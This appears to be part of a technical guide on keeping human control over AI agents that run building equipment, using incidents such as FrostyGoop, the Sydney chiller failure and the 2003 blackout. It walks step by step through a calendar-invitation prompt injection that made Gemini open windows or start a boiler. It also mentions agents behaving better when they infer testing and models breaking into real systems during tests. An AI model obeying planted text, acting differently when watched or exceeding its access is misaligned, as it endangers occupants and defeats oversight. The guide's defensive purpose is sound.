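Dragos' *How to Protect Against FrostyGoop*, which draws on information from Ukraine's security service, says that the attackers' commands made heating controllers take false measurements and malfunction. Some controllers were open to the internet, and the controllers were poorly separated from the rest of the company's network. Dragos has only "moderate confidence" that the attackers used the malicious program it had found. The commands travelled over Modbus, an old industrial protocol that in its basic form can't check who sent a message. Such equipment can't enforce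 a ranking of authority, because the controller can't distinguish the site operator from an intruder or an agent.

The accounts disagree about the damage:

- LB.ua's *Lviv neighbourhood left without heating, hot water by hacker attack* (2024) cites the city council's count of 324 heating points shut down, 175 of which were running again the same day.
- UNN's *In Lviv, hot water and heating have been restored* reports that by the next morning every house in the district had heat and 98% had hot water.
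- Dragos describes a two-day loss of heating, and Dragos' *Intelligence Brief* adds that the company supplied more than 600 apartment buildings.
- In The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*, the security service speaks of more than 600 households and a quick recovery.

The figure of 600 households is hard to believe, because it would mean fewer than two households for each of the 324 heating points in a district of apartment blocks. Six hundred buildings, or about two per heating point, would be much more plausible. Judging by the council's figures, most homes were probably cold for about a day, and the two days may include repairs made after the heat was back.

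None of these accounts explains how staff restarted the heating points, so the case is weak evidence about manual control. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, recommends that companies build a manual mode into such systems and practise switching to it.

### Instructions inside a calendar invitation

Strangers can also use prompt injection to make an authorized agent send commands for them. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed how this could happen with Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which can read a user's calendar and operate devices in their home.

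The attacker needed only the user's email address. The steps were simple:

1. The attacker sent a calendar invitation whose title contained instructions for the assistant.
2. The user asked Gemini about upcoming events, and Gemini read the title.
3. The instructions told it to wait for an ordinary word of thanks.
4. When the user thanked it, Gemini turned on the boiler, opened the windows or switched on the lights.

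Google had tried to prevent this. Gemini consists of a central model and several specialized agents, and the calendar agent could not start the agent that controls the home. But it passed the invitation's title to the central model, which could start the home agent and treated the title as a request from the user.

The researchers used only their own accounts and filmed the results. On their own scale, they rated opening a window as a critical risk, partly because a burglar could climb in, and turning on the boiler as a high risk. The videos are good evidence that the attack could work on a product in everyday use, but not of how often it would. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes a related version that started a video call, in which the instructions take effect when the user asks about the calendar, though not every time.

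Nassi and colleagues told Google about the problem on 22 February 2025 and gave it 90 days to respond. Google then added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and programs that look for hidden instructions. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had them on video, and said that the defences reached all users before the study came out. Nassi and colleagues scored the threats again with such defences in place and put the remaining risks between very low and medium. The main evidence that the fixes work comes from Google's own tests.

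In January 2026, *The Promptware Kill Chain* placed the invitation among a series of attacks that had grown from a single planted instruction into several linked steps. Google's measures make this attack harder but don't remove its cause, which is that a language model receives the user's request and the invitation's title as text in the same conversation. Newer models may be better at telling the two apart, but an agent that runs a building may read tenants' emails, work orders and room bookings, which contain text from far more strangers than one person's calendar does.

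### Giving the agent its own identity

The agent needs its own account and must never use the caretaker's. The site operator can then see in the log which commands came from the agent, and can disable its account without locking out a person. Some equipment, such as basic Modbus controllers, can't check who sent a command. A gateway has to make that check, and commands must reach the controllers only through the gateway.

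A command should have the agent's rank even when the agent is passing on an occupant's request. Otherwise, anyone who writes an invitation that the agent reads could gain the occupant's authority over the boiler. If a request needs the occupant's rank, the occupant can use the wall control or confirm the command on a screen that the agent can't operate. The screen has to show the actual command, such as "open bedroom window", because a prompt like "Allow Gemini to continue?" would not have alerted anyone.

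This is a nuisance for most people and a barrier for someone who can't reach a wall control and runs the home by voice. That person needs a separate device that responds to a few fixed commands without passing speech through the language model. For actions that are easy to reverse, such as switching on a lamp, it is better to let the agent act without confirmation.

### Keeping the credentials on site

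At Minnechaug, the school with the stuck lights, the district had no administrative access to its own lighting server. An owner can avoid this by making the final payment conditional on receiving the credentials. In CISA's advisory, the KNX Association recommends that installers set the security key in every project and give it to the building's owner with the project documents.

The owner needs more than one password. A locked cabinet on site should hold:

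- the administrator password for every controller and server, and any device keys;
- a copy of each controller's program and settings, with the software needed to load them;
- mechanical keys to the plant room and panels;
- the names of the people who may open the cabinet.

Only someone in the building can steal a password list kept on paper in a cabinet, and a numbered seal will show whether the cabinet has been opened. The list should not also be in a shared folder where the agent can read it. Once a year, someone who did not install the system should try every password with the internet disconnected, because vendors often change a password during a repair and forget to tell the owner.

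Vendors still need remote access for some repairs. The site operator can switch it on for an afternoon and then off, and the vendor can use a named account instead of a master password shared across all its customers.

### Keeping access rights away from the agent

An agent that can change passwords, user accounts or device keys can lock everyone out by accident. Suppose someone asks it to improve the building's security. It reads the advice to set a key on every KNX device, does so, and then loses the keys when its session ends. The building's operators are then locked out of their own devices, as happened at the German office.

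The agent's account should therefore have no permission to create or delete users, set keys, install software, edit the ranking or extend its own rights. The gateway or the controller has to enforce this, as with the limits on the agent's commands.

A complete ban would also rule out useful jobs. For example, a receptionist may want the agent to issue visitor passes. The door system can give the agent one command, which creates a pass that opens only the front entrance and expires the same evening. For broader access, such as a new caretaker's card, the agent can prepare the form and a person can submit it. The agent should not be able to cancel anyone's card, because the person it shuts out may be on the way to fix a fault.

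### Providing a physical reset

If someone loses or steals the credentials, the owner needs a way to regain control without them. Each controller should have a reset that works only by hand, such as a button behind a locked panel door. The reset should remove all passwords and keys, disconnect the controller from the network and start a simple stored program that keeps the equipment safe. A blank controller would leave the heating off until an engineer arrived with a copy of the program. The reset should not affect the protection system.

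Resetting 300 devices one at a time, at five minutes each, would take 25 hours, so equipment that people need within the hour must also have a manual override that bypasses the locked devices. In the German office, the breakers served as that override for the lights, but they would not have helped with a motorized shutter that had stopped halfway.

Before ordering 300 units of a device, a buyer can ask for one sample, set a password on it, and try to get it working again without using the password or calling the vendor.

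## Making sure people notice in time and can act

An operator who has the authority, password and working switch needed to override an agent can still reach the equipment after the damage is done. Anyone who counts on a person as a safeguard first has to check that the person would have enough time to intervene.

### Adding up the minutes

To stop a wrong action, someone has to notice it, work out what is wrong, get to the equipment and do something that works:

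time to detect + time to diagnose + time to reach the equipment + time to act < time to harm

If the left side is larger, even a well-built manual override can't protect against that fault, so the protection has to be automatic.

Suppose an agent switches off the compressor of a supermarket's cold store at 2 a.m., and the food spoils after three hours. The temperature alarm sounds after 30 minutes. It takes 5 minutes to wake the technician, who spends 15 minutes at a laptop finding the cause, drives for 45 minutes and needs another 20 to get the compressor running. The total is 115 minutes, which is within the three hours but leaves little room for delays such as a flat phone battery or a snowstorm. If the response may take only half the time to harm, as with a watchdog timer, the limit is 90 minutes and this response plan fails.

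The supermarket could train an employee who lives ten minutes away to restart the compressor, which would cut the total to 80 minutes. Or the local controller could restart it without anyone's help when the temperature reaches a fixed limit, whatever the agent does. Either way, the supermarket should base its figures on a bad night, because almost any plan will look good on an average one.

The time people have to notice and act is also easy to overestimate. It runs out when the remedy would no longer work, which can be well before anything breaks.

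### Thirteen chillers in Sydney

At 08:41 UTC on 30 August 2023, early evening in Sydney, a lightning strike 18 miles from a Microsoft data centre site caused a voltage dip that shut down chillers, which cool the water used to cool the servers. According to Microsoft's final review, quoted at length by DatacenterDynamics, some chillers restarted by themselves but 13 did not. Technicians went from building to building, climbing to the roofs to restart them one after another.

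When they got to the last five chillers, the water in that cooling loop was too hot because the two halls full of servers it cooled had kept adding heat. A built-in protection stops a chiller from starting with hot water, which could damage it.

| Time (UTC) | Minutes since the dip | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 08:43 | 2 | The five chillers failed to restart |
| 10:30 | 109 | Monitoring showed storage and databases failing |
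| 11:15 | 154 | Repeated attempts to restart the five had failed |
| 11:34 | 173 | Staff began shutting down the remaining servers in the two halls |
| 12:12 | 211 | The chillers were running again |
| 13:30 | 289 | The halls were back to normal temperatures |

The first four rows come from Microsoft's preliminary review, as summarized in Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023), and the last two rows come from Microsoft's final review. Global-Roam's *Operational Incident beginning 20:40 on Wed 30 Aug 2023* (2023), a customer's log, dates the reviews to 2 and 21 September.

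The reviews give different numbers of failed chillers because they cover different areas. The preliminary review counted only the seven chillers that served the two halls. All five that were running failed, and according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, only one of the two on standby worked. The final review counted every chiller on the site that needed a manual restart. Both counts are correct, but only the larger one explains why the technicians arrived too late.

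The staffing figure also needs correcting. The preliminary review reported a night team of three and called it too small. Microsoft later explained that the three were only the people who could reset chillers, and that other staff were on site.

The order of the restarts mattered more than the size of the team. To illustrate with invented times, suppose the water stayed cool enough for 60 minutes, the technicians needed 15 minutes to recognize the problem and reach the roof, and each restart took 8 minutes including the walk. If the two halls came last, their first chiller would be ninth on the list and would start after 15 + 9 × 8 = 87 minutes, which is too late. The halls needed at least four chillers, and one standby unit was already running. If the technicians had started with the halls' chillers, they would have had the other three running after 15 + 3 × 8 = 39 minutes.

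Microsoft has since changed its procedure so that technicians begin with the chillers that carry the most heat. Microsoft believes the original team would have been large enough if it had worked in that order, but it also raised the night team to seven until it had fixed the software that should have restarted the chillers.

Michael Hughes, who runs Microsoft's data centres in the region, argued that nobody should have had to run across a roof, because software should handle restarts. John Booth, a data centre consultant, saw a more basic design flaw and thought the dip should have triggered the backup generators. Both points are consistent with how little time staff had, which made automatic restart the real protection. Engineers have to choose and test restart behaviour as they would any other failure state.

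Shutting down the servers finally let the water cool, and the chillers were running 38 minutes later. As a second automatic protection, a fixed rule could have shut down the less important servers while the water was still below the restart limit. According to Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident* (2023), Microsoft was improving its reporting of the water temperature so that staff could decide on a shutdown sooner.

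People who depend on someone else's equipment usually find out even later. Global-Roam, a software company with systems in the data centre, noticed the first effects about two hours after the dip, and its staff concluded that they had few options except to wait. A building whose agent runs in a distant data centre is in the same position, so its own monitoring has to detect that the agent has gone offline before the provider announces it.

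### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

In Sydney, staff were slow to reach the right equipment. During the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada, operators in Ohio did not know that anything was wrong. The Register (2004) reported that the official investigation listed the silent failure of an alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, among the direct causes.

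The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reports that the last valid alarm reached FirstEnergy's control room at 14:14. The alarm program had apparently stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate readings. Operators could have found the trouble by checking the screens one by one, but they had no reason to, because they took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well.

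Several clues followed:

- At 14:32 a neighbouring power company, AEP, phoned about a high-voltage line that had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for it.
- At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed. A backup took over, but it inherited the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later.
- Operators' screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, at times took up to 59 seconds.
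- Pens on the control room's paper charts drew flat lines, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

The servers automatically paged the company's IT staff, who worked on the problem but did not tell the control room. At 15:05 another high-voltage line tripped without the operators knowing. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the main server. Its diagnostics showed every program running, so they thought they had fixed the problem. But the alarm program was still frozen, and nobody asked the operators whether alarms were coming in again.

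For over an hour, nobody in the control room understood that the computers were failing. When callers described problems on the grid, the operators relied on outdated information and dismissed the warnings. The backup server did not help because it ran the same stalled software, which was another common-cause failure.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organizations rather than to the failure of the alarm processor. That is fair in the case of the alarm failure, because software can stall in any control room, and FirstEnergy's system could have had an alarm for its own failure but didn't.

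### Alarms too fast to read

Operators can also miss a problem when too many alarms go off at once. In July 1994, there was an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that in the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

Almost three decades later, a longer flood of alarms preceded a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. On 20 September 2022, liquid overfilled several vessels, and two employees released the contents of one onto the ground. The vapour caught fire and killed them both. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists the alarm flood as one of four safety issues. Control room operators had faced 3,712 alarms in nearly 12 hours, which the board concluded had contributed to delays and mistakes.

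AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, reports from the investigation that a person can respond to at most about 10 alarms in 10 minutes. Toledo had 281 alarms in the worst 10 minutes and averaged about 52 every 10 minutes over the 12 hours.

The trouble started almost 24 hours before the fire, when water began to collect in part of the plant. In theory, that left plenty of time to detect, diagnose and act. The alarms were part of the explanation, but operators also had no procedure for liquid in the vessel concerned. A time calculation that allows 15 minutes for diagnosis assumes that someone can spend those 15 minutes thinking, which they can't do when a new alarm sounds every few seconds.

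Alarm floods happen because engineers set alarms one at a time. If a pump stops, the flow drops, the pressure falls, a tank empties and something downstream overheats. Each of these may need its own alarm, but together they make the pump alarm hard to find. The control system can show the stopped pump at the top and group the expected consequences under it.

The refinery, now under a new name, has also begun tracking alarm floods daily and monthly, according to the Chemical Safety Board's summary of the company's response. Staff review every case where a console exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes and decide what to change. A building operator can get the same count from an ordinary BMS log. An agent that changes forty setpoints in a minute could start an alarm flood by itself, so limiting how fast it sends commands protects the operators as well as the equipment.

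### Letting a model filter the alarms

Vendors now offer AI models to sort alarms. Lichtenberg reports that close to 90% to 95% of the alarms from the security and door systems at Nvidia's Voyager building were false, according to Honeywell's chief technology officer, and that Nvidia had eight or nine people on each shift clearing them. Honeywell trained one of Nvidia's language models on its own engineering knowledge to separate real alarms from noise. Honeywell says this cut unnecessary alerts from the BMS by up to 90%. Operators can open each alarm the model has classified and mark whether they agree.

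People who spend a shift dismissing false alarms will eventually dismiss a real one, so using a model to filter them out is sensible. But the published figure covers only the false alarms that the filter removed. The filter's safety depends on how many real alarms it also removed, and Honeywell has not published that number.

Suppose a building produces 1,000 alarms a day, of which 70 are real. A filter that removes 90% of the false ones leaves 93 false alarms. If it also hides 2% of the real ones, operators see about 162 alarms a day, and 42% of those are real instead of 7%. This makes their work much easier, but the filter also hides about ten real alarms a week that someone might otherwise have noticed.

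Checking the alarms hidden by the filter at random is a slow way to find the real ones. The filter hides about 838 alarms a day, of which one or two are real, so a person who reads 50 of them a day will find a real one roughly every twelve days. It is quicker to create real alarms on purpose, for example by propping open a door or warming a sensor, and count how many get through. If 300 are created and all get through, the filter probably hides fewer than 1% of alarms of those kinds. The result is weak evidence about rare alarms that nobody thought to create.

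A few rules reduce the risk:

- Alarms about fire, gas or a tripped protection system go straight to a person and never pass through the model.
- The filter moves doubtful alarms to a second list and never deletes them.
- An alarm that stays active or comes back returns to the main list automatically.
- An agent that controls a piece of equipment doesn't filter the alarms about it, because the same misunderstanding could produce both the wrong command and the decision to hide the warning.

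Repairing the source of false alarms is better still. If a misaligned door contact causes 200 a day, a technician can fix it in half an hour, and then nobody needs a model to recognize those alarms.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is about people who supervise automatic plants. Designers often regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. This leaves the operator to do the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate and to monitor the automated ones.

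Operators take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than usual. But skill fades without practice, and operators get none while the automation runs the equipment. After some years, an experienced operator may be no more skilled than a beginner.

It is also hard to learn the plant's current state quickly. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone just woken by an alarm has to gain the same understanding while the problem gets worse. Estimates of "time to diagnose" should include the time this takes, but most leave it out.

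Relying on people to keep watch doesn't work well either. Experiments had already shown that people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, and Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarms failed. Twenty years later, alarms failed in Ohio and nobody noticed for over an hour.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a radiator valve slowly clogs, the controller will open it a little more each week, and the room will stay at 21 °C until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. An agent that compensates well will hide such faults for longer, so its log should trigger an alarm when the valve has to open further and further to hold the same temperature.

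Later research has mostly supported Bainbridge, with some refinements. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. The harm was greatest once the automation went beyond presenting information and began choosing actions, as an AI agent does.

Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognizing a failed instrument. If the same holds for building staff, a caretaker may no longer know which handwheel to turn, even though they will remember how to turn one.

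A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* offers some evidence on newer AI too. It followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and was not a controlled trial, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. Finding growths is also a visual task, quite unlike running a boiler.

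These problems are not a reason to avoid automation, and Bainbridge did not argue that they were. If Microsoft's new software restarts the chillers every time, customers will be better off than with any number of technicians restarting them by hand. But the technicians will then do manual restarts even less often, so they will need more practice for when the software fails.

### Staffing for the worst credible event

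Staffing should be based on the worst set of failures that could plausibly happen at once. If a single voltage dip can stop every chiller, a night team that can deal with only one failed chiller is not enough. In a building, the worst case might be a power cut that stops every fan and pump, or an agent that has sent bad setpoints to every floor.

Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, told DatacenterDynamics that there is no rule of thumb for how many people a site needs, because every site differs. Each site has to calculate the number from what the people on shift must check, maintain and do in an emergency. Booth said that three is normal for a night shift, which suggests that many other sites would have had the same trouble as Microsoft.

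An owner who can't pay for enough people can either automate the protection or let the agent control only equipment that would take longer to cause harm than the available staff would need to notice and act. In a building with no night staff, the second option might mean letting the agent run the radiators around the clock but the steam boiler only during the day.

### Drills with a stopwatch

Microsoft's preliminary review found that its written procedure for restarting the chillers was slow to carry out across so many of them. Davis thought a well-planned drill might have revealed the need for more staff. It would probably also have exposed the bad restart order.

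A useful drill times each stage of the response separately. Someone creates a harmless fault, such as a fan that the agent appears to have switched off, without telling staff which fan it is. An observer records when staff notice the fault, identify its cause, reach the panel and get the fan running again. If finding the cause takes 25 minutes, a faster route to the plant room won't help much, but a better screen might.

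At least one drill a year should happen at night or on a public holiday. Staff should do it without the agent's help, because in a real fault the agent itself may have failed. The measured times then replace the estimates in the sum. If the total no longer fits within the time available, the owner has to change something before the agent can keep controlling that equipment.

### An alarm for the alarm system

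FirstEnergy's diagnostics showed that its alarm program was running, even though the program was not raising alarms. A reliable check therefore has to follow the same route as a real alarm, from the controller through the server to the operator's screen or phone.

A controller can raise a test alarm every five minutes. A separate watchdog timer in the control room, with its own battery and buzzer, sounds if six minutes pass without one. At FirstEnergy, such a timer would have sounded by about 14:20, more than half an hour before the backup server failed. The test alarm should restart the timer without appearing on the operators' list, or operators will start to ignore it.

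If a model filters the alarms, one test alarm should pass through the model and a second should take the direct route reserved for fire and gas alarms. After any repair, the technician should trigger a real alarm and ask the operator whether it appeared. When the timer sounds, staff need a short written plan for reading the important gauges in person until the alarms work again.

### Approval requests that someone can read

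Many buyers of AI agents rely on a person to approve each command. That is a form of detection, and the same limits apply. The number of requests a person can properly read is:

requests per shift = minutes available for reading them ÷ minutes for each

Suppose a building operator can spare 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift to review an agent's requests, and needs 4 minutes to read each one and compare it with a gauge. The operator can review 10 requests, but an agent that proposes a change every 15 minutes will send 32. The operator will soon approve requests without reading them, and those approvals will look in the log like careful human decisions.

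The way to cut the number is to let the agent make small, reversible changes within fixed limits and ask only about the rest. Combining 40 changes into one request doesn't reduce the work, because the operator still has 40 things to check. Each request should state:

- what will change, with the present and proposed values;
- which reading it is based on, with a link to a second, independent one;
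- what could go wrong, and how long the operator would have to reverse it;
- when the request expires.

If nobody answers an agent's approval request, the request must expire, and the equipment then keeps its last safe setting or switches to fallback control. Treating silence as consent would give the agent the most power when nobody is reading its requests, such as at 3 a.m. If waiting for an answer could cause harm within minutes, the decision is too urgent for an approval request and should follow a fixed rule.

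An approval rate of 100% over several hundred requests is a warning sign. Either the agent is asking about things that don't need a person, or the person has stopped reading. The owner can test whether operators are reading by occasionally inserting a request that is plainly wrong, such as heating an empty hall to 35 °C, with the controller set to refuse it whatever the operator answers. If operators approve two out of ten of these test requests, the owner knows roughly how often they miss a bad one, and can have the agent send fewer requests until operators catch the test ones.

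## Testing the agent before it gets control and after every change

Planting bad requests shows how often operators miss an agent's mistakes. The owner also needs to know how often the agent makes them, preferably before it can control any equipment. Measuring that takes more stages of commissioning than a thermostat needs, because an agent's answers can vary and its supplier can replace the model at any time.

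### Five stages

| Stage | What to measure | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation: the agent runs a model of the building | Broken limits, spread between repeated runs, response to invented faults | Any harmful command, after which engineers change the design and start again |
| 2. Real controllers with no plant attached | Whether commands arrive with the right unit, priority and expiry, and whether the watchdog works | A command that reaches the wrong output or outlives its expiry |
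| 3. Advice only: the agent reads live data and a person decides | How often operators reject the advice, and why | Harmful advice, or live readings unlike any in the simulation |
| 4. One reversible actuator | Requested against measured position, comfort compared with a similar room, whether overrides hold | A protection trip, a failed override or a command nobody can explain |
| 5. Wider control, one type of equipment at a time | The same, plus alarms per hour and effects between systems | The same, starting with the newest equipment |

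In the second stage, engineers test the agent on a workbench, using the same type of controller as the building but with lamps and meters in place of the motors. They can pull out the network cable, cut the power or send a setpoint in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius without risking damage to the building's equipment.

Having the agent only give advice is an incomplete test because it never has to respond to the results of its own commands. Suppose it recommends lowering the boiler temperature slightly every hour and the operators ignore it. The rooms stay warm, and no one can tell from the log that following the advice would have left them cold by evening. In the fourth stage, the agent controls something slow and easy to undo, such as the radiator valve in a storeroom. A door lock or a burner would be a bad first choice. The engineers at ENEOS Materials followed a similar order.

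Before each stage begins, someone should write down the conditions for moving the agent to the next stage or back to an earlier one, because after months of work the people running the project will be tempted to explain a failure away.

### How many clean runs are enough

The rule for the highest plausible error rate, 3 ÷ n, also works in reverse:

error-free commands needed ≈ 3 ÷ acceptable error rate

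If the owner will accept one wrong command in 1,000, the agent has to issue about 3,000 test commands without an error. At 96 commands a day, that takes 31 days. If one error occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the test has to run to roughly 4,700 commands, or 49 days. If the engineers change the agent because of the error, the count restarts at zero because the earlier commands came from a different system.

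The arithmetic treats each command as a separate trial, which overstates the evidence. Ninety-six commands on one mild day in May are closer to a single trial, and they are very little evidence of how the agent will perform in January. The test plan therefore also needs to list the conditions the agent must be tested in, such as a hard frost, a heatwave, a public holiday and a power cut. The rare ones can be simulated. An agent that will control heating should spend at least part of a winter giving advice before it gets control.

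Engineers also have to test the same situation many times, because an agent's answers can vary between runs. In the building studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed, one multi-agent system gave different energy-saving recommendations from run to run. If an agent gives a dangerous answer to a certain set of readings 5% of the time, a single run will miss the problem 95% of the time, twenty runs 36% of the time, and sixty runs about 5% of the time. The worst answer matters more than the average, which can hide it. If 59 runs set an office to 20 °C and one sets it to 12 °C, the average is still a comfortable 19.9 °C.

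### Three failures during planned work

All these tests describe the system as it was on the day. Then someone updates a computer or replaces a power supply.

On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down for 48 hours after an engineer installed a software update on one computer on the plant's business network (Krebs, 2008, *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, Washington Post). The update was meant to synchronize data between this computer and a control system, according to a passage from the Post quoted in Garabito's *Software Update Shuts Down Nuclear Power Plant*. When the computer restarted, it reset the control system's data, and the safety systems mistook the missing data for a drop in cooling water.

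The plant's notice to the regulator, in NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), also describes a real loss of water. The reactor lost feedwater, its normal water supply, and shut down automatically. The water level fell to about 60 inches below the gauge's zero mark, still roughly 90 inches above the top of the fuel, before backup cooling restored it. The plant was investigating the cause and did not mention software. The two accounts would agree if the reset data had led the control system to cut off the feedwater, but that is a guess. Both are consistent with the protection having worked.

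The second case was much worse. On 9 September 2010, a gas pipeline burst under a neighbourhood in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) traces the rupture to a badly welded section from 1956, which the pipeline's owner, PG&E, had failed to detect. It gave way when the pressure rose during electrical work at a terminal 39 miles away:

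- At 3:36 p.m. and again at 4:03, the technician at the terminal phoned the control centre. He asked if the incoming valves would close when they failed, and if he could bypass the station while he worked.
- At 5:21 a short circuit cut the power to the pressure sensors.
- At 5:22 the regulating valves opened. The workers beside them did not know until the control centre told them three minutes later.
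- At 6:11 the pipe burst.
- At 7:46, after 95 minutes, mechanics closed the last valve needed to isolate the break.

The investigators' explanation of why the valves opened changed slightly. NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2010) described a 24-volt supply that had dropped to about 7 volts or less, and a valve that lost its signal. CPUC, California's utilities regulator, noted in an early order that the valve was designed to open fully when it lost its signal. CPUC later said the valves opened because the sensors lost power. A table of failure states therefore needs to cover sensors as well as actuators, and show what a controller will do when each one loses power or signal.

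The pressure rose only modestly, to 386 pounds per square inch near the weak section. That was about 3 more than the previous peak in 2003 and below the 400 that PG&E considered the line's limit. A sound pipe would presumably have withstood it. But people doing planned work rarely know which part of the system is already weak, so they can't assume a small disturbance will be harmless.

The third case was at an Equinix data centre in Singapore. During a planned upgrade on 14 October 2023, a contractor wrongly sent a signal that closed the valves from the chilled-water tanks, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Equinix blames Singapore outage on third party contractor*. The halls heated up, and the computers of two banks, DBS and Citibank, shut down. About 2.5 million payments and cash withdrawals could not go through, according to the government's answer to parliament in Mondo Visione's *Oral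 Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On Banking Services Disruption* (2023). Both banks tried to switch to their backup data centres, but a network setting at DBS and a connection problem at Citibank delayed the switch until early the next day.

### Asking what the equipment will do during the work

At San Bruno, a technician did ask the right question, but only by phone after the job was under way, an hour and three-quarters before the short circuit. The NTSB took the calls as a sign that nobody had worked out the answers in advance. The form that authorized the work did not name the equipment that would be affected and left the sequence of steps blank, although PG&E had filled in a similar form in detail two years earlier. It warned that the terminal would not work normally but did not explain how. After the explosion, a control room operator still believed the job "wasn't supposed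 to affect anything."

The Merrimack Valley job had the same gap, since its instructions left out the sensing lines. It is less clear whether Hatch and Singapore did, because the accounts don't describe what anyone had assessed beforehand. The contractor in Singapore may have sent the wrong command in a well-planned job, so a plan should also cover what happens if someone makes the most likely mistake.

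Before any work on the equipment or on a computer connected to it, one person can fill in a page with these points:

- what will lose power, signal or data, on purpose or by mistake;
- what each actuator will do then, and what each sensor will read;
- which valves staff will lock in position beforehand;
- who watches the readings, and who can stop the job;
- how to put everything back.

For San Bruno, the NTSB thought such an assessment might have led staff to lower the pressure upstream or lock the regulating valves before starting work, either of which would have taken little effort.

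The agent should be disconnected the whole time people are working on the equipment, with the equipment under fallback or manual control. Otherwise, the agent may mistake the work for a fault and try to correct it. If a technician stops one fan to replace its belt, an agent could respond to the low airflow by starting the next fan, whose guard a colleague has just removed. Padlocking the power switch is still necessary, because something other than the agent may be able to start the fan.

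Planned work also reduces backup capacity. w.media's *Major power outage at Equinix SG1 in Singapore* (2025) reports that two halls at another Equinix site lost power for over an hour because equipment failed during scheduled maintenance, while the backup supply was reduced. Owners can schedule planned work for a time when a failure would do little harm, such as May for a boiler pump.

### A wheat field in a simulator

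Experiments on agents have mostly been short. Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026), in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, tested a longer task, growing wheat in a crop simulator over a 241-day season. Each day the system could water the field, add one of three nutrients or do nothing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna filled four roles and was called once a day for each. The first role summarized the readings, the second chose an action and the third could adjust the amount. A fixed program then blocked the command if it was invalid, and the fourth role reviewed the result.

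The model had no training for the task. The researchers compared it with a reinforcement learning controller that had practised for about a million steps under one set of weather and soil conditions. They then moved both to a different place, year and soil:

| Result | Language-model agents | Trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Yield where the controller had trained (kg per hectare) | 4,152 | 5,976 |
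| Yield in the new place (kg per hectare) | 6,519 | 110 |
| Irrigation where the controller had trained (cm) | 21 | 141 |
| Irrigation in the new place (cm) | 28.5 | 113 |

In the conditions the trained controller was built for, the agents produced 69% of its yield with far less water. After the move, the trained controller nearly killed the crop, while the agents did well. This suggests that language models may cope better with conditions that nobody trained them for. It also suggests that buying a controller because it worked in another building is risky. Neubauer and colleagues describe a similar limit in a language model for diagnosing faults, which scored nearly 100% on air handlers but needed separate training for chillers.

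The study is much weaker evidence on reliability. Kaushik and colleagues report yields instead of success rates, give a single result for each condition, and don't list typical failures, so an owner can't tell how often such a system would ruin a crop. The simulator also carried out every command exactly, with no jammed valves or drifting sensors. The researchers plan to test the system on real plants next.

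The third role, which checked each action, could raise or lower the amount of water but not cancel the watering. If the second role called for watering a field that was already wet, the third could only reduce the dose to the minimum of half a centimetre. This limit would be a mistake in a building, because a checker for real equipment has to be able to reject an action.

### Mistaking real equipment for a simulation

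In 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

Staged testing can lead a building agent to confuse the simulator with the real building. An agent may spend weeks in a simulator that uses the building's real room names, then receive the same kind of messages from the building itself. If it treats the live plant as another simulation, it may try something it would otherwise avoid. It could also act more carefully in the simulator because it infers that it is being tested, which would make the test results look better than its later behavior in the building.

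The instructions should therefore be the same at every stage and describe the equipment as real. Simulated readings also need some of the noise, gaps and delays of live ones, which engineers can get by replaying the building's own records. None of this guarantees that the agent will judge correctly, so the test system has to be physically separate from the plant. The simulator and workbench controllers need their own network and passwords, with no cable or wireless link to the plant. To check this, an engineer can send a harmless command from the test system to a live valve and confirm that the valve doesn't move.

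People make this mistake too. If the workbench controller has the same device number as the one in the plant room, an engineer who plugs a laptop into the wrong socket could run a fault test on the real boiler. Different device numbers and a brightly coloured border on every test screen make this mistake less likely.

### Experiments that nobody can undo

A failed attempt on physical equipment can disable it, so an agent may not be able to read the error message and try again as it can when writing software. In a 2026 laboratory exercise by the security company Forescout, AI-written code permanently disabled an industrial controller.

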